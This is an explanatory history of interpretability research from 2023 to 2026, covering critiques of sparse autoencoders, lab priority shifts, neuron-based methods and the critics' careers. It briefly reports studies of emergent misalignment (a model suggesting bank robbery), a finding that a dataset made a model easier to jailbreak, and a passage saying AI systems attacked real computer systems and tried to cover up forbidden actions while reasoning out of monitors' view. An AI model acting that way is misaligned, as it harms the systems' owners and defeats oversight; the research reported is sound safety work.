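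A longtime sceptic of interpretability, who had left it out of the 2021 research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah. The sceptic later added that they were surprised how many readers disagreed.

David Bau, a co-author of the paper that introduced the fact-editing method ROME, responded at a NeurIPS workshop. In *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), Bau compared the field to Venetian glassmaking in the 17th century, when that craft was itself changing. Bau had also given feedback on a draft of Google DeepMind's post.

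Four days after the post appeared, Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defended the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao wrote that the programme was far from dead. Gao argued that knowing a model's mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really happening, and pointed to progress in finding simpler circuits that match the model more faithfully, including OpenAI's latest work on circuit sparsity. Most critiques of autoencoders need not undermine this defence, because someone can want a full explanation of a network without expecting an autoencoder to provide it.

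*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a later reply, agrees with Google DeepMind that research needs grounding in real behaviour and data, but finds both sides incomplete and proposes a third approach. Another later reply, the personal blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, calls the pragmatic view "quietly broken" and tells researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. But Google DeepMind's proxy tasks included some tests of understanding, such as Anthropic's exercise in finding a model's hidden objective.

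### OpenAI looks for the causes of bad behaviour

OpenAI used autoencoders for the kind of discovery that Google DeepMind still recommended. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. For *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), an OpenAI team that by then included Aleksandar Makelov trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When they asked the model for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

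The team trained an autoencoder on the base model underlying GPT-4o and looked for latents that became more active after the bad training. The one that stood out was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "misaligned persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the badly trained models almost eliminated such answers in the model trained on insecure code, but reduced them less in the one trained on bad legal advice. Steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes made the answers incoherent, and OpenAI acknowledged that steering can be a "blunt instrument".

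This method could still miss the cause, because the latents that change most in activity need not be the ones that produce the behaviour. In December, Tom Dupré la Tour and Dan Mossing proposed a more direct way to choose them. For each latent, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimated how much less likely a given answer would become if the activation along the latent's direction $d_i$ went back to its average:

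$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $\bar{a}$ is its average over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer. The first factor measures how strongly the direction can affect the answer, and the second measures how unusual its value is on this prompt. One gradient calculation gives an estimate for all two million latents, whereas an exact test would need a separate model run for each one.

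They compared 35 pairs of good and bad answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, the 100 latents that differed most in attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 that differed most in activity. The same latent ranked first both times. It was active on heated political argument in ordinary text, and raising its activity increased misalignment by 53% in one test and undesirable validation by 40% in the other.

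The 2023 critique of subspace patching also applies to this formula. If $d_i$ mixes a disconnected direction with a dormant one, the dormant part can make the first factor large and the disconnected part can make the second large. The latent then gets credit even though neither part would get any by itself. The risk is smaller than with DAS because the list of directions is fixed, but the steering tests can't rule out this error.

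Dupré la Tour and Mossing compared their chosen latents with random ones, a useful control, but not with a difference of means. AxBench's results suggest making that comparison, and the difference would have been easy to compute from their pairs of answers. They cited the papers that introduced and scaled autoencoders, and their review of related work covered attribution methods but not the critiques. In a companion post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Dupré la Tour looked at the latents that became less active after bad training. Restoring the one whose activity had fallen most brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model tested. The latent was therefore useful for correcting the models, whether or not a method that needs less compute would have found a similar direction.

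### Anthropic's transcoders

Anthropic published its main work on transcoders in March 2025, the same month that Google DeepMind announced its change of priorities. The technical reason for using transcoders was older, so the timing alone doesn't show that the two laboratories were responding to the same critiques. Researchers tracing a circuit need to know how one latent affects another in a later layer, and an MLP lies between them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* explained in 2024 that an autoencoder latent typically combines an enormous number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear step. The resulting circuits can be too large to study.

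A transcoder avoids this because it imitates the MLP, so the researcher can trace the computation through the transcoder instead. If latent $i$ has activity $f_i(x)$ and writes along the direction $d_i$, and a later latent $j$ reads along the direction $e_j$, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ (ignoring the model's normalisation steps) is

$$f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The second factor depends only on the learned weights, so the researcher can calculate it once for all inputs. An attribution graph maps the largest contributions, from the words of the prompt to the answer. Anthropic built its graphs with cross-layer transcoders, in which one latent can write to several later layers. The company used these graphs to find that Claude plans the rhyme "rabbit" in advance.

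The team presented the work on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's research site, as the second step of a long-standing plan to identify the features a model uses and then describe how they interact. The work therefore continued the autoencoder programme. A transcoder solves the problem of the intervening MLP, but it is still a learned dictionary of sparse units with some error left over. Google DeepMind reported finding, in a footnote to its December post, that transcoders had strengths and weaknesses similar to those of autoencoders. Potts seems to have agreed, since the 2026 rap *Methodological disaster zone* also mocked transcoders as "unnatural wares".

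Anthropic also kept working on autoencoders. In June, its *Circuits Updates* (2026) included an early report on a version that averages over a whole turn of conversation, and described autoencoders as "a valuable tool". A month earlier, the company had introduced a more radical alternative that replaces the list of latents with explanations in ordinary language (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Subhash Kantamneni, one of the paper's three lead authors, had also co-led the MIT probing study.

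### Back to neurons

The other alternative was to go back to the units that sparse autoencoders had displaced. Many current models use a kind of neuron with a gate. Each neuron $i$ adds a multiple of one fixed vector $w_i$ to the residual stream:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i, \qquad a_i(x) = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

The SiLU function acts as the gate, which is close to zero when $g_i \cdot x$ is strongly negative and grows as $g_i \cdot x$ increases above zero. The other factor can have either sign, so a neuron can push the residual stream along $w_i$ or in the opposite direction. Researchers call these directions the neuron's two poles. A neuron that seems hard to interpret when they study all its activations together may make more sense when they study each pole separately.

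Aryaman Arora and Zhengxuan Wu, the AxBench lead authors and prominent critics of autoencoders, made this case before Anthropic or Goodfire did. Their paper with Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which ICML accepted for 2026, reported that MLP neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs". They found circuits by using gradients to estimate each neuron's effect, and about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects. This result removes one common reason for training a dictionary, which was the assumption that a circuit made of neurons would be too large to follow.

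In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further and disputed superposition, the theory that had motivated autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the main evidence for superposition in image models was a misreading, partly Cammarata's own. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah had found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they thought later neurons would recover the car signal. Cammarata wrote that no later neuron does this, and that nobody had published a second circuit of the right kind.

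The image model InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later engineering improvements that help deep layers learn. After that, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things. This is good evidence that faults in the old design caused much of the difficulty in interpreting its neurons. It is less clear that the same explanation covers language models, which have to represent far more concepts.

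In Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, Cammarata preliminarily estimated that about 90% of neuron poles had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

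The estimate depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata described a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job with new branches, but a stricter judge could count two or three. Weak activations make jobs harder to count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata discussed these problems and warned against relying on a single score.

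In a companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic tests and argued that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. They also compared neurons with random directions, the kind of control that critics had asked for. To test sparsity, they kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons (about 7.8%) in the active parts of a Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by 2.9%.

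That figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token grew about twentyfold. An independent estimate based on the models' published dimensions is that it grew from roughly 14,000 to 290,000. Each of those neurons might still have one clear function, so the result does not refute Cammarata's estimate. But a person could not examine 290,000 neurons to explain one token, and would still need a method for selecting the few that matter to a question.

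testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the Goodfire work but objected that the results depend on the prompts researchers use. Part of the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in situations nobody has tried. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on familiar text may fail there, much as the "living room" latent failed in French.

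Others in the field quickly began using neurons too. In November, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expected to use a set of tools rather than rely on neurons alone, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He considered MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already, but wanted other methods for attention and the residual stream.

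### Anthropic tests the old objections

Later in November, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic examined why researchers had given up on neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) listed three objections: a neuron responds to many unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept seems to change between layers, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They tested each objection by looking at what a neuron adds to the output, and used the J-lens to read a neuron's vector as words. Anthropic had introduced the J-lens in July, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) designed it to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words.

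One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. These inputs share only the name, so the neuron seems to respond to unrelated things if someone studies only what activates it. Its automated description, based on such inputs, didn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their measure differs from Cammarata's and is more lenient toward neurons like this one, because it counts a shared name as one concept.

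They answered the second objection by moving neurons' output vectors to other layers and finding that the vectors kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The third objection partly held up. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

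In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons with other tools on practical tasks. They found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. Because neurons need no extra training, matching a trained method is a more useful result for them than for an autoencoder. Critics of autoencoders had been demanding comparisons with simple and supervised methods since 2024, although the posts' summaries don't present this one as a response to them.

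The researchers who returned to neurons gave reasons that concerned neurons themselves. Shone and Dunlap opened with the papers that had turned researchers away from neurons, including *Towards Monosemanticity*. They cited a 2025 paper by Tim Lawson, one of the Bristol critics, but only for evidence that representations change between layers. Cammarata opened with the errors in the case for superposition. Neither opening mentioned random baselines, the probing results or the earlier neuron work by Arora and colleagues. Summaries like these are weak evidence of how fully the researchers credited others, but they do show which arguments the researchers thought had changed the case for studying neurons.

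### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, a year after Google DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic described a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, the team had moved substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

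Lindsey's reasons came from the behaviour of newer models. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time. These needs would have grown even if sparse autoencoders had passed every test, but they left the team less time to wait for a complete dictionary of features, and the tests since 2023 had given it little reason to expect one soon.

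## Publication, credit and jobs: what happened to the critics

By late 2026, several people who had written these critiques were working at, or publishing with, laboratories that had promoted sparse autoencoders. Others had stayed at universities or worked independently. Nearly all the main critiques had appeared at a leading conference. It is harder to tell whether the criticism helped or harmed anyone's career, because most of the critics had strong publication records or existing ties to laboratory staff.

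### Where the critiques appeared

Most of the critiques appeared first as online preprints and then at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML.

| Work | First posted | Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Editing facts without locating them (Hase, Bansal and colleagues) | 2023 | NeurIPS 2023 |
| Subspace patching (Makelov, Lange and Nanda) | November 2023 | ICLR 2024 |
| The Stanford reply on subspace patching | January 2024 | None |
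| Autoencoders against labelled features (Makelov, Lange and Nanda) | May 2024 | ICLR 2024 workshop, then ICLR 2025 |
| AxBench | January 2025 | ICML 2025, spotlight |
| Autoencoders on random networks (Heap and colleagues) | January 2025 | ICLR 2026 |
| Probing on 113 datasets (Kantamneni and colleagues) | February 2025 | ICML 2025 |
| Partly random autoencoders (Korznikov and colleagues) | February 2026 | ICML 2026 |

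Conferences label a small share of the papers they accept as spotlights. AxBench and the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues reached ICML about half a year after they first appeared online, and the paper by Korznikov and colleagues took about as long in 2026.

The Bristol paper took longer to be published. Heap and colleagues posted it on 29 January 2025 and revised it almost exactly a year later, and ICLR published it in 2026 under a new title. It is not clear whether another conference rejected it in the meantime.

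Three of the four Bristol authors published a constructive paper sooner. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues), which appeared at ICML 2025, proposed a new kind of autoencoder designed to make a model's computations sparse as well as its activations. This is weak evidence that reviewers prefer new methods to complaints about old ones, because it rests on one pair of papers from one group, and the same conference accepted the MIT study and gave AxBench its spotlight.

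The Stanford reply to Makelov, Lange and Nanda is the only item in the table not published at a conference. Wu's CV, which covers the period up to at least late 2025, still lists it as a preprint. Wu and the other Stanford researchers may never have submitted it, since replies to a single paper are often hard to publish. Either way, the critics had the more prestigious publication in that dispute.

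Critical evaluation had also won a prize before most of these papers existed. Wu's CV lists a best paper award at BlackboxNLP 2023, a workshop on interpreting language models, for *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which Wu and Geiger co-wrote. Favourable work was recognised too. Makelov's follow-up paper, which found that autoencoders could match labelled features, was a spotlight at a 2024 ICML workshop.

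Credit for the patching critique varies between websites. ML Anthology's publication list for Aleksandar Makelov gives four authors for the ICLR version, including Geiger. The MATS website and Makelov's own page name only Makelov, Lange and Nanda. Both match the 2023 preprint, perhaps because nobody updated them after Geiger joined.

### Where the critics went

The next table covers the critics from 2023 to 2025. "Earlier ties" means links to technology companies or laboratory staff before or during the work.

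| Critic | Position at the time | Earlier ties | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandar Makelov | MATS fellow, 2023 | Nanda was mentor | OpenAI, 2025 |
| Georg Lange | MATS fellow, 2023 | Nanda was mentor | Independent, 2026 |
| Atticus Geiger | Stanford, and own research group from October 2023 | Nanda was a co-author | Research with Goodfire, 2025–26 |
| Zhengxuan Wu | Stanford PhD student, 2025 | Internships at Amazon (2023) and Meta (2024) | Google DeepMind, 2026 |
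| Aryaman Arora | Stanford PhD student, 2025 | Internship at Apple (2022) | Same, plus part-time work at Transluce |
| Peter Hase | PhD student at North Carolina, 2023 | Internships at Meta (2021) and Google (2022) | Anthropic residency, 2024; Schmidt Sciences and Stanford, 2025 |
| Thomas Heap | Bristol PhD student, 2025 | Farnik was a co-author | None found |
| Tim Lawson | Bristol PhD student, 2025 | Farnik was a co-author | None found |
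| Lucy Farnik | Bristol PhD student, 2025 | Nanda and Conmy were mentors, 2023–24 | Published again with Bristol colleagues, 2025 |
| Subhash Kantamneni | MIT master's student, 2025 | Nanda's group at MATS | A lead author of an Anthropic paper, 2026 |
| Joshua Engels | MIT graduate student, 2025 | Nanda's group at MATS | Second author of Google DeepMind's strategy post, December 2025 |

Korznikov and colleagues published their paper only in 2026, and David Chanin published his benchmark audit the same year, so it is too early to learn much from their later jobs. Chanin had close links to laboratory staff before the audit. He had helped create SAEBench, the benchmark he audited, with co-authors including Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Sam Marks of Anthropic, according to ML Anthology's *Tigges, Curt*.

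### Makelov and Lange

Makelov's 2023 critique was about distributed alignment search, a Stanford method. Makelov turned to autoencoders afterwards, with increasingly favourable results. This order of events does not fit well with the idea that OpenAI hired a critic of the tool it relied on.

Makelov's own page, from about mid-2024, describes an independent researcher who had recently finished MATS. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on OpenAI's study of models trained on bad advice, lists Makelov as one of six core contributors. The paper first appeared in June 2025, so Makelov moved to OpenAI within about a year.

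The paper relies on a sparse autoencoder, and the team used steering to test which latents caused the bad behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had also judged latents by what the latents could control, though it is not known who at OpenAI proposed this test.

OpenAI had other reasons to be interested in Makelov, who had a doctorate in computer science from MIT and had co-written a 2018 ICLR paper on making networks resistant to inputs designed to fool them. A laboratory could have hired Makelov for that record, the autoencoder work, the critique, or all three.

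Lange is a useful comparison because Lange and Makelov jointly led both the patching critique and the first autoencoder evaluation. In a profile on Manifund, a funding website, Lange describes working with Makelov and Nanda on both subjects as a MATS scholar. Before that, Lange was a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, working on computer vision.

Lange's 2026 profile at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research, lists Lange as "Independent" and based in Berlin. The project is to build AI agents that trace circuits as a human researcher would, by forming hypotheses about a model's features and testing them with interventions. Lange also wants the agents to improve dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Both leaders of the 2023 critique therefore went on to work with such dictionaries, Lange outside a laboratory and the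 other inside one. The critique cannot explain that difference, because they wrote it together, and Lange may well prefer to work independently.

### The Stanford group

In 2025, Wu announced a job search on a personal page and listed AxBench there among a few selected works. By 2026, Wu had finished the doctorate and was working on interpretability at Google DeepMind, whose autoencoders had done badly in AxBench.

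Wu was therefore not hiding the critique from employers, and it did not stop Google DeepMind from hiring Wu. It is unclear whether the critique helped, because the rest of Wu's record gave Google DeepMind many other reasons to make the hire. Wu's CV lists 40 papers, including spotlights at NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025 for new methods of changing a model through its activations. It also lists pyvene, a software library for interventions such as activation patching.

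Arora, the other lead author of AxBench, began the doctorate later and was still a student in 2025–26. An earlier version of Arora's website listed AxBench under "Greatest hits". According to *Recruiting*, Arora's page for students looking for projects, Arora is also a part-time researcher at Transluce, the non-profit laboratory where the two AxBench leads did their work on neurons.

Arora is still critical of autoencoders. In a later version of the page, Arora proposes training AI agents to do interpretability research and asks what tools they should have, adding that "SAE features seem to be the wrong choice". Another proposed student project is the same kind of test that made AxBench known. It would compare activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, with simple prompting. Arora expects the oracles to do poorly and suggests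 that the student could then help improve them.

Sources on Geiger's career differ. According to Geiger's CV, Geiger finished a Stanford doctorate in linguistics in December 2023. In October 2023, Geiger had started a remote, non-profit research group with a grant from the funder Open Philanthropy. Geiger's own undated page mentions only that group.

Goodfire's pages show a second connection. Its *Stanford Guest Lectures* page lists a lecture Geiger gave at Stanford in autumn 2025 as one of three that "we gave". The lecture covered interchange interventions and distributed alignment search, the method at the centre of the 2023 dispute. Goodfire's *Research* page also names Geiger as first author of an article from May 2026. None of this establishes whether Geiger was an employee.

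A month later, Geiger co-wrote *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), which used sparse autoencoders to study what a model would learn from preference data, or pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers looked for latents whose activity differed significantly between the two kinds of answer and treated each as a hypothesis about what training would reward. This led them to find that training on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, made a model easier to jailbreak.

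This is a discovery task, so using autoencoders for it does not contradict AxBench, which Geiger also co-wrote. But Bhalla and colleagues also mention autoencoders as a reasonable choice for steering, citing the rebuttal by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov. By then Geiger had co-written a method, a critique of it, a reply to that critique, a benchmark unfavourable to autoencoders, and a paper that uses them, so it would be a mistake to class Geiger as either a critic or a defender.

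### Hase, and the two authors from MIT

Hase showed in 2023 that where patching locates a fact is a poor guide to where an edit will work. According to his own page, NeurIPS accepted the paper that year, along with two others. He had interned at Google Research the previous summer and held a Google fellowship for his doctorate.

In 2024, he began a residency at Anthropic, working with Sam Bowman on AI safety. The page mentions one paper from the residency, on whether reasoning models' written reasoning accurately reflects how they reach their answers. That topic has little to do with patching, so the localisation paper was at most a small part of why he got the residency.

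In July 2025, Hase announced that he had become a visiting scientist at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and a visiting researcher at Stanford with Christopher Potts. A later Schmidt Sciences page, *Peter Hase*, lists him as a Senior Science Associate working on its programmes in AI interpretability and trustworthy AI. Those programmes offer a different kind of influence from a laboratory job, because they can fund work that no laboratory has chosen to do.

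The two leaders of the probing study had closer links to the laboratories from the start, because they did the study in Nanda's group. One of them, Subhash Kantamneni, was a master's student of Max Tegmark at MIT in April 2025 and had a place on a doctoral programme at Berkeley, according to a conference biography (SCAI, *Subhash Kantamneni*, 2025). Thirteen months later, Kantamneni was one of three lead authors on Anthropic's paper about natural language autoencoders.

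Engels had the same adviser. The two had set out hoping the method would work, and Engels's master's thesis, finished in May 2025, was titled *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*. By December, Engels had a place at Google DeepMind and was the second author, after Nanda, of the post in which the laboratory gave up on complete reverse-engineering and stated its new direction.

Still, Nanda had already supervised Engels's work, and someone who has done a good project with a team's leader has an obvious way to join that team, whatever the project concluded.

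### The Bristol group

Heap and colleagues look most like outsiders, because none of the four worked at a laboratory. But the CV of one of them, Farnik, lists a MATS placement from November 2023 to July 2024 to study circuits with sparse autoencoders under Nanda and Conmy, both at Google DeepMind. The random-network paper appeared six months after the placement ended.

Farnik had also planned to look for failures as part of a doctorate. According to the project summary on Farnik's University of Bristol page, the plan was to "publish a concrete case study" of an area where interpretability with autoencoders fails, and then to find methods that do better.

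Heap, the lead author, came from another subject, probabilistic inference, which Heap's own page describes researching under Laurence Aitchison. Heap's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists 2025 as the expected end of the doctorate. Before Bristol, Heap worked in industry on speech recognition and data science. Lawson also came from industry, having built analysis software at the chip company Graphcore, according to Lawson's University of Bristol page. The page also mentions plans to use ideas from neuroscience to study language models.

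Searches for later jobs found nothing for either of them. This doesn't show that anyone sidelined them, because researchers often neglect their websites. Makelov's page still described an independent researcher after the move to OpenAI, and Geiger's did not mention Goodfire. A doctorate due in 2025 may also have run late, and someone whose main subject was probabilistic inference may have returned to it.

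### How MATS produced critiques

Makelov, Lange, Kantamneni, Engels and Farnik all worked with Nanda in the MATS programme. The programme therefore contributed to the patching critique, the first comparison of autoencoders with labelled features, and the probing study, and it had trained a co-author of the random-network paper.

The MATS format suits critiques of existing methods. A cohort spends 12 weeks in Berkeley, and some members continue for another 6 to 12 months in London. That is enough time to test an existing method, but little time to invent one and show that it works. Testing is easier when laboratories have already published the models that are expensive to train. Kantamneni and Engels, for example, could use Gemma Scope instead of training their own autoencoders. Mentors also supply ideas, as Nanda did for the patching project.

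MATS did not particularly favour criticism, though. Hoagy Cunningham had helped to develop sparse autoencoders there, and the programme's website lists *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, which tried to help developers by providing a fair test of their autoencoders. It used models trained on chess and Othello, where researchers know in advance which concepts a good autoencoder should find, such as a knight on a certain square.

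Laboratory staff do much of the mentoring at MATS. OpenAI's Dan Mossing, the contact author of the persona paper, and Tom Dupré la Tour, who also worked on it, are both mentors. The MATS page *Neel Nanda*, which describes his current projects for applicants, follows the pragmatic approach that Google DeepMind announced in December 2025. So when Nanda's priorities changed, the projects open to newcomers did too. The next critiques from MATS will probably concern whatever methods the mentors now use.

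### The people who built autoencoders

A few examples do not suggest that people who wrote favourable papers in the same years did worse than the critics. If laboratories were rewarding criticism in particular, the critics should have done better.

Cunningham went from MATS to co-writing an Anthropic paper in less than a year, a faster move than any of the critics made. Dupré la Tour and Mossing were already at OpenAI when they did their best-known work with autoencoders. Before that, Dupré la Tour was a core developer of scikit-learn, a standard machine learning library, and Mossing was a neuroscientist. Both backgrounds would have been useful to a lab whatever they thought of autoencoders.

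Joseph Bloom, another MATS alumnus, co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., January 2025) still listed Bloom there, but Bloom has since joined a team that assesses the risk of models deceiving their developers. The career of Aidan Ewart, a co-author of an early paper in favour of autoencoders, is as hard to trace as Heap's and Lawson's. Ewart's forum profile still describes a mathematics undergraduate at Bristol who wants to work in AI safety.

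Several of these builders were also critics. In December 2024, Patrick Leask, a doctoral student at Durham, presented the BatchTopK autoencoder, a design that Korznikov and colleagues later tested against random baselines. Four months later, according to AI Forensics' page on him, he presented *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* at ICLR. The title contradicts one of the main early hopes for the method, that an autoencoder would find the model's own basic concepts. Leask's co-authors included Bloom, Nanda and Curt Tigges. Tigges also worked on SAEBench and, by October 2026, was the first author of Goodfire's paper on neurons.

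Conmy's list is similarly mixed. It includes papers that use sparse autoencoders to interpret image generators, as well as SAEBench and the Google DeepMind post that lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders. Comparing the careers of critics and builders would therefore require deciding how to classify a large share of the people involved.

### What the job moves can show

Five of the eleven people in the table later worked or published with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Publishing a serious critique of these tools therefore did not shut people out of the laboratories, though this does not show that it improved anyone's chances.

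One reason is that people who wrote the same critique often had different outcomes. Makelov and Lange wrote theirs together, as did Wu and Arora, but only one of each pair is known to have joined a laboratory. Differences in experience or career stage could explain this. Another is that the links usually predated the critiques. Six of the eleven had worked with Nanda by the time their critique was published, and Hase and Wu had been interns at large technology companies.

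None of the critics seems to have published a first-hand account of gaining or losing a job, a place or a grant because of a critique. Wu and Arora did display AxBench prominently, which suggests that they were proud of it.

Critics who did badly would be the hardest to find. The table starts from critiques that became well known, nearly all of which reached a major conference. It leaves out anyone who dropped a negative result because a mentor was discouraging, failed to get it published, or left the field afterwards and stopped updating their website. Any penalty for criticism would have fallen mostly on these people.

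A fairer comparison would follow everyone who started at the same time. MATS would be a good place to try this because it publishes its fellows' papers by project. Someone could classify the projects of all the interpretability fellows in one cohort as critical, constructive or unfinished, then find out what each fellow was doing two years later.

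## Whether criticism counted only when insiders made it

Christopher Potts wrote in the annotations to the rap released in June 2026 that most negative evaluations of sparse autoencoders "carried little weight". In his view, attitudes shifted only when influential insiders began criticizing the method, and then they shifted too far.

### Potts's account

Potts estimates that people identified the whole field with sparse autoencoders from about 23 May 2024, around the time of Golden Gate Claude, until 26 March 2025, when Google DeepMind published its negative post. He often met junior researchers who could not imagine another approach. He compares this to discussing carpentry with someone who turns out to mean only hammers. He likens the later change of opinion to learning that jigsaws suit only some cuts and concluding that carpentry is useless.

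He has a personal stake in thinking that people undervalued outside work, because he co-wrote AxBench, advised its lead authors, and signed the 2024 reply on patching. He admits to "sour grapes" in one of the song's lines about Anthropic's freedom to work without benchmarks. But he had already expressed doubts on 5 August 2024, more than five months before AxBench came out, when he tweeted that the "rapid convergence around SAEs seems premature" because no record of empirical successes justified dropping the alternatives.

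### Dates and forum votes

The best-known critiques from outside the laboratories came out too soon before Google DeepMind's post to show whether the field would have ignored them without it. AxBench and the Bristol paper on random networks appeared in January 2025 and the MIT probing study in February, at most two months before the post. Almost any paper that cites these critiques will have come out after the post, so citation counts can't show whether the critiques or the post changed researchers' minds.

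Earlier criticism extends the period covered. LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index of the forum's posts on the subject, lists each post's points as of April 2026. Points are votes weighted by the voter's standing on the forum.

| Post | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do autoencoders find "true features"? (Demian Till) | February 2024 | 76 | 33 |
| Autoencoders find 9 of 180 board features in a model of Othello (Robert_AIZI) | March 2024 | 62 | 24 |
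| Reconstruction errors are "pathological" (wesg) | March 2024 | 108 | 16 |
| Comments on *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Robert_AIZI) | June 2024 | 98 | 8 |
| The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong (Lewis Smith) | August 2024 | 235 | 29 |
| Google DeepMind's negative results | March 2025 | 117 | 15 |
| Negative results on a grouped design (Joshua Engels) | May 2025 | 76 | 3 |

The DeepMind post received only slightly more points than a complaint about reconstruction errors had a year earlier, and half as many as Smith's earlier essay. *Towards Monosemanticity* had 289. So forum readers were paying attention to criticism before March 2025, although the most popular critical post came from someone who worked at Google DeepMind. Robert_AIZI also knew the method, and had written a post in 2023 that compared Anthropic's dictionary learning "to ours".

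People can upvote a critique without changing their work, though, and Potts's complaint is about how much weight critiques were given rather than how many people read them. A better measure is how much people kept writing about the method. An independent count of about 170 posts in the index found 59 in the six months from 26 March 2024 and 42 in the next six. It found 18 and then 12 in the two six-month periods after the DeepMind post. Posting fell most steeply when Potts said it did, but it was already declining. The count covers one forum and depends on people tagging their posts, so the drop could mean that people lost faith in the method or that they moved to other venues.

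### Reasons to give the DeepMind post more weight

The field may have changed its view in March 2025 simply because the evidence had accumulated. Smith and colleagues explained their own change of course this way. They wrote that no individual negative result was a strong update, since nobody yet knew which tasks suited autoencoders best, and they listed AxBench and the MIT study among their reasons. Outside criticism therefore influenced at least the insiders who then persuaded everyone else, an indirect effect that Potts's account leaves out.

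It is less clear how much the outside results influenced the team. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda traced the change to the team's own work. He said of the months it spent improving reconstruction in early 2024, "I honestly don't think I learned that much". By that account, the team had begun to doubt its measures before AxBench existed.

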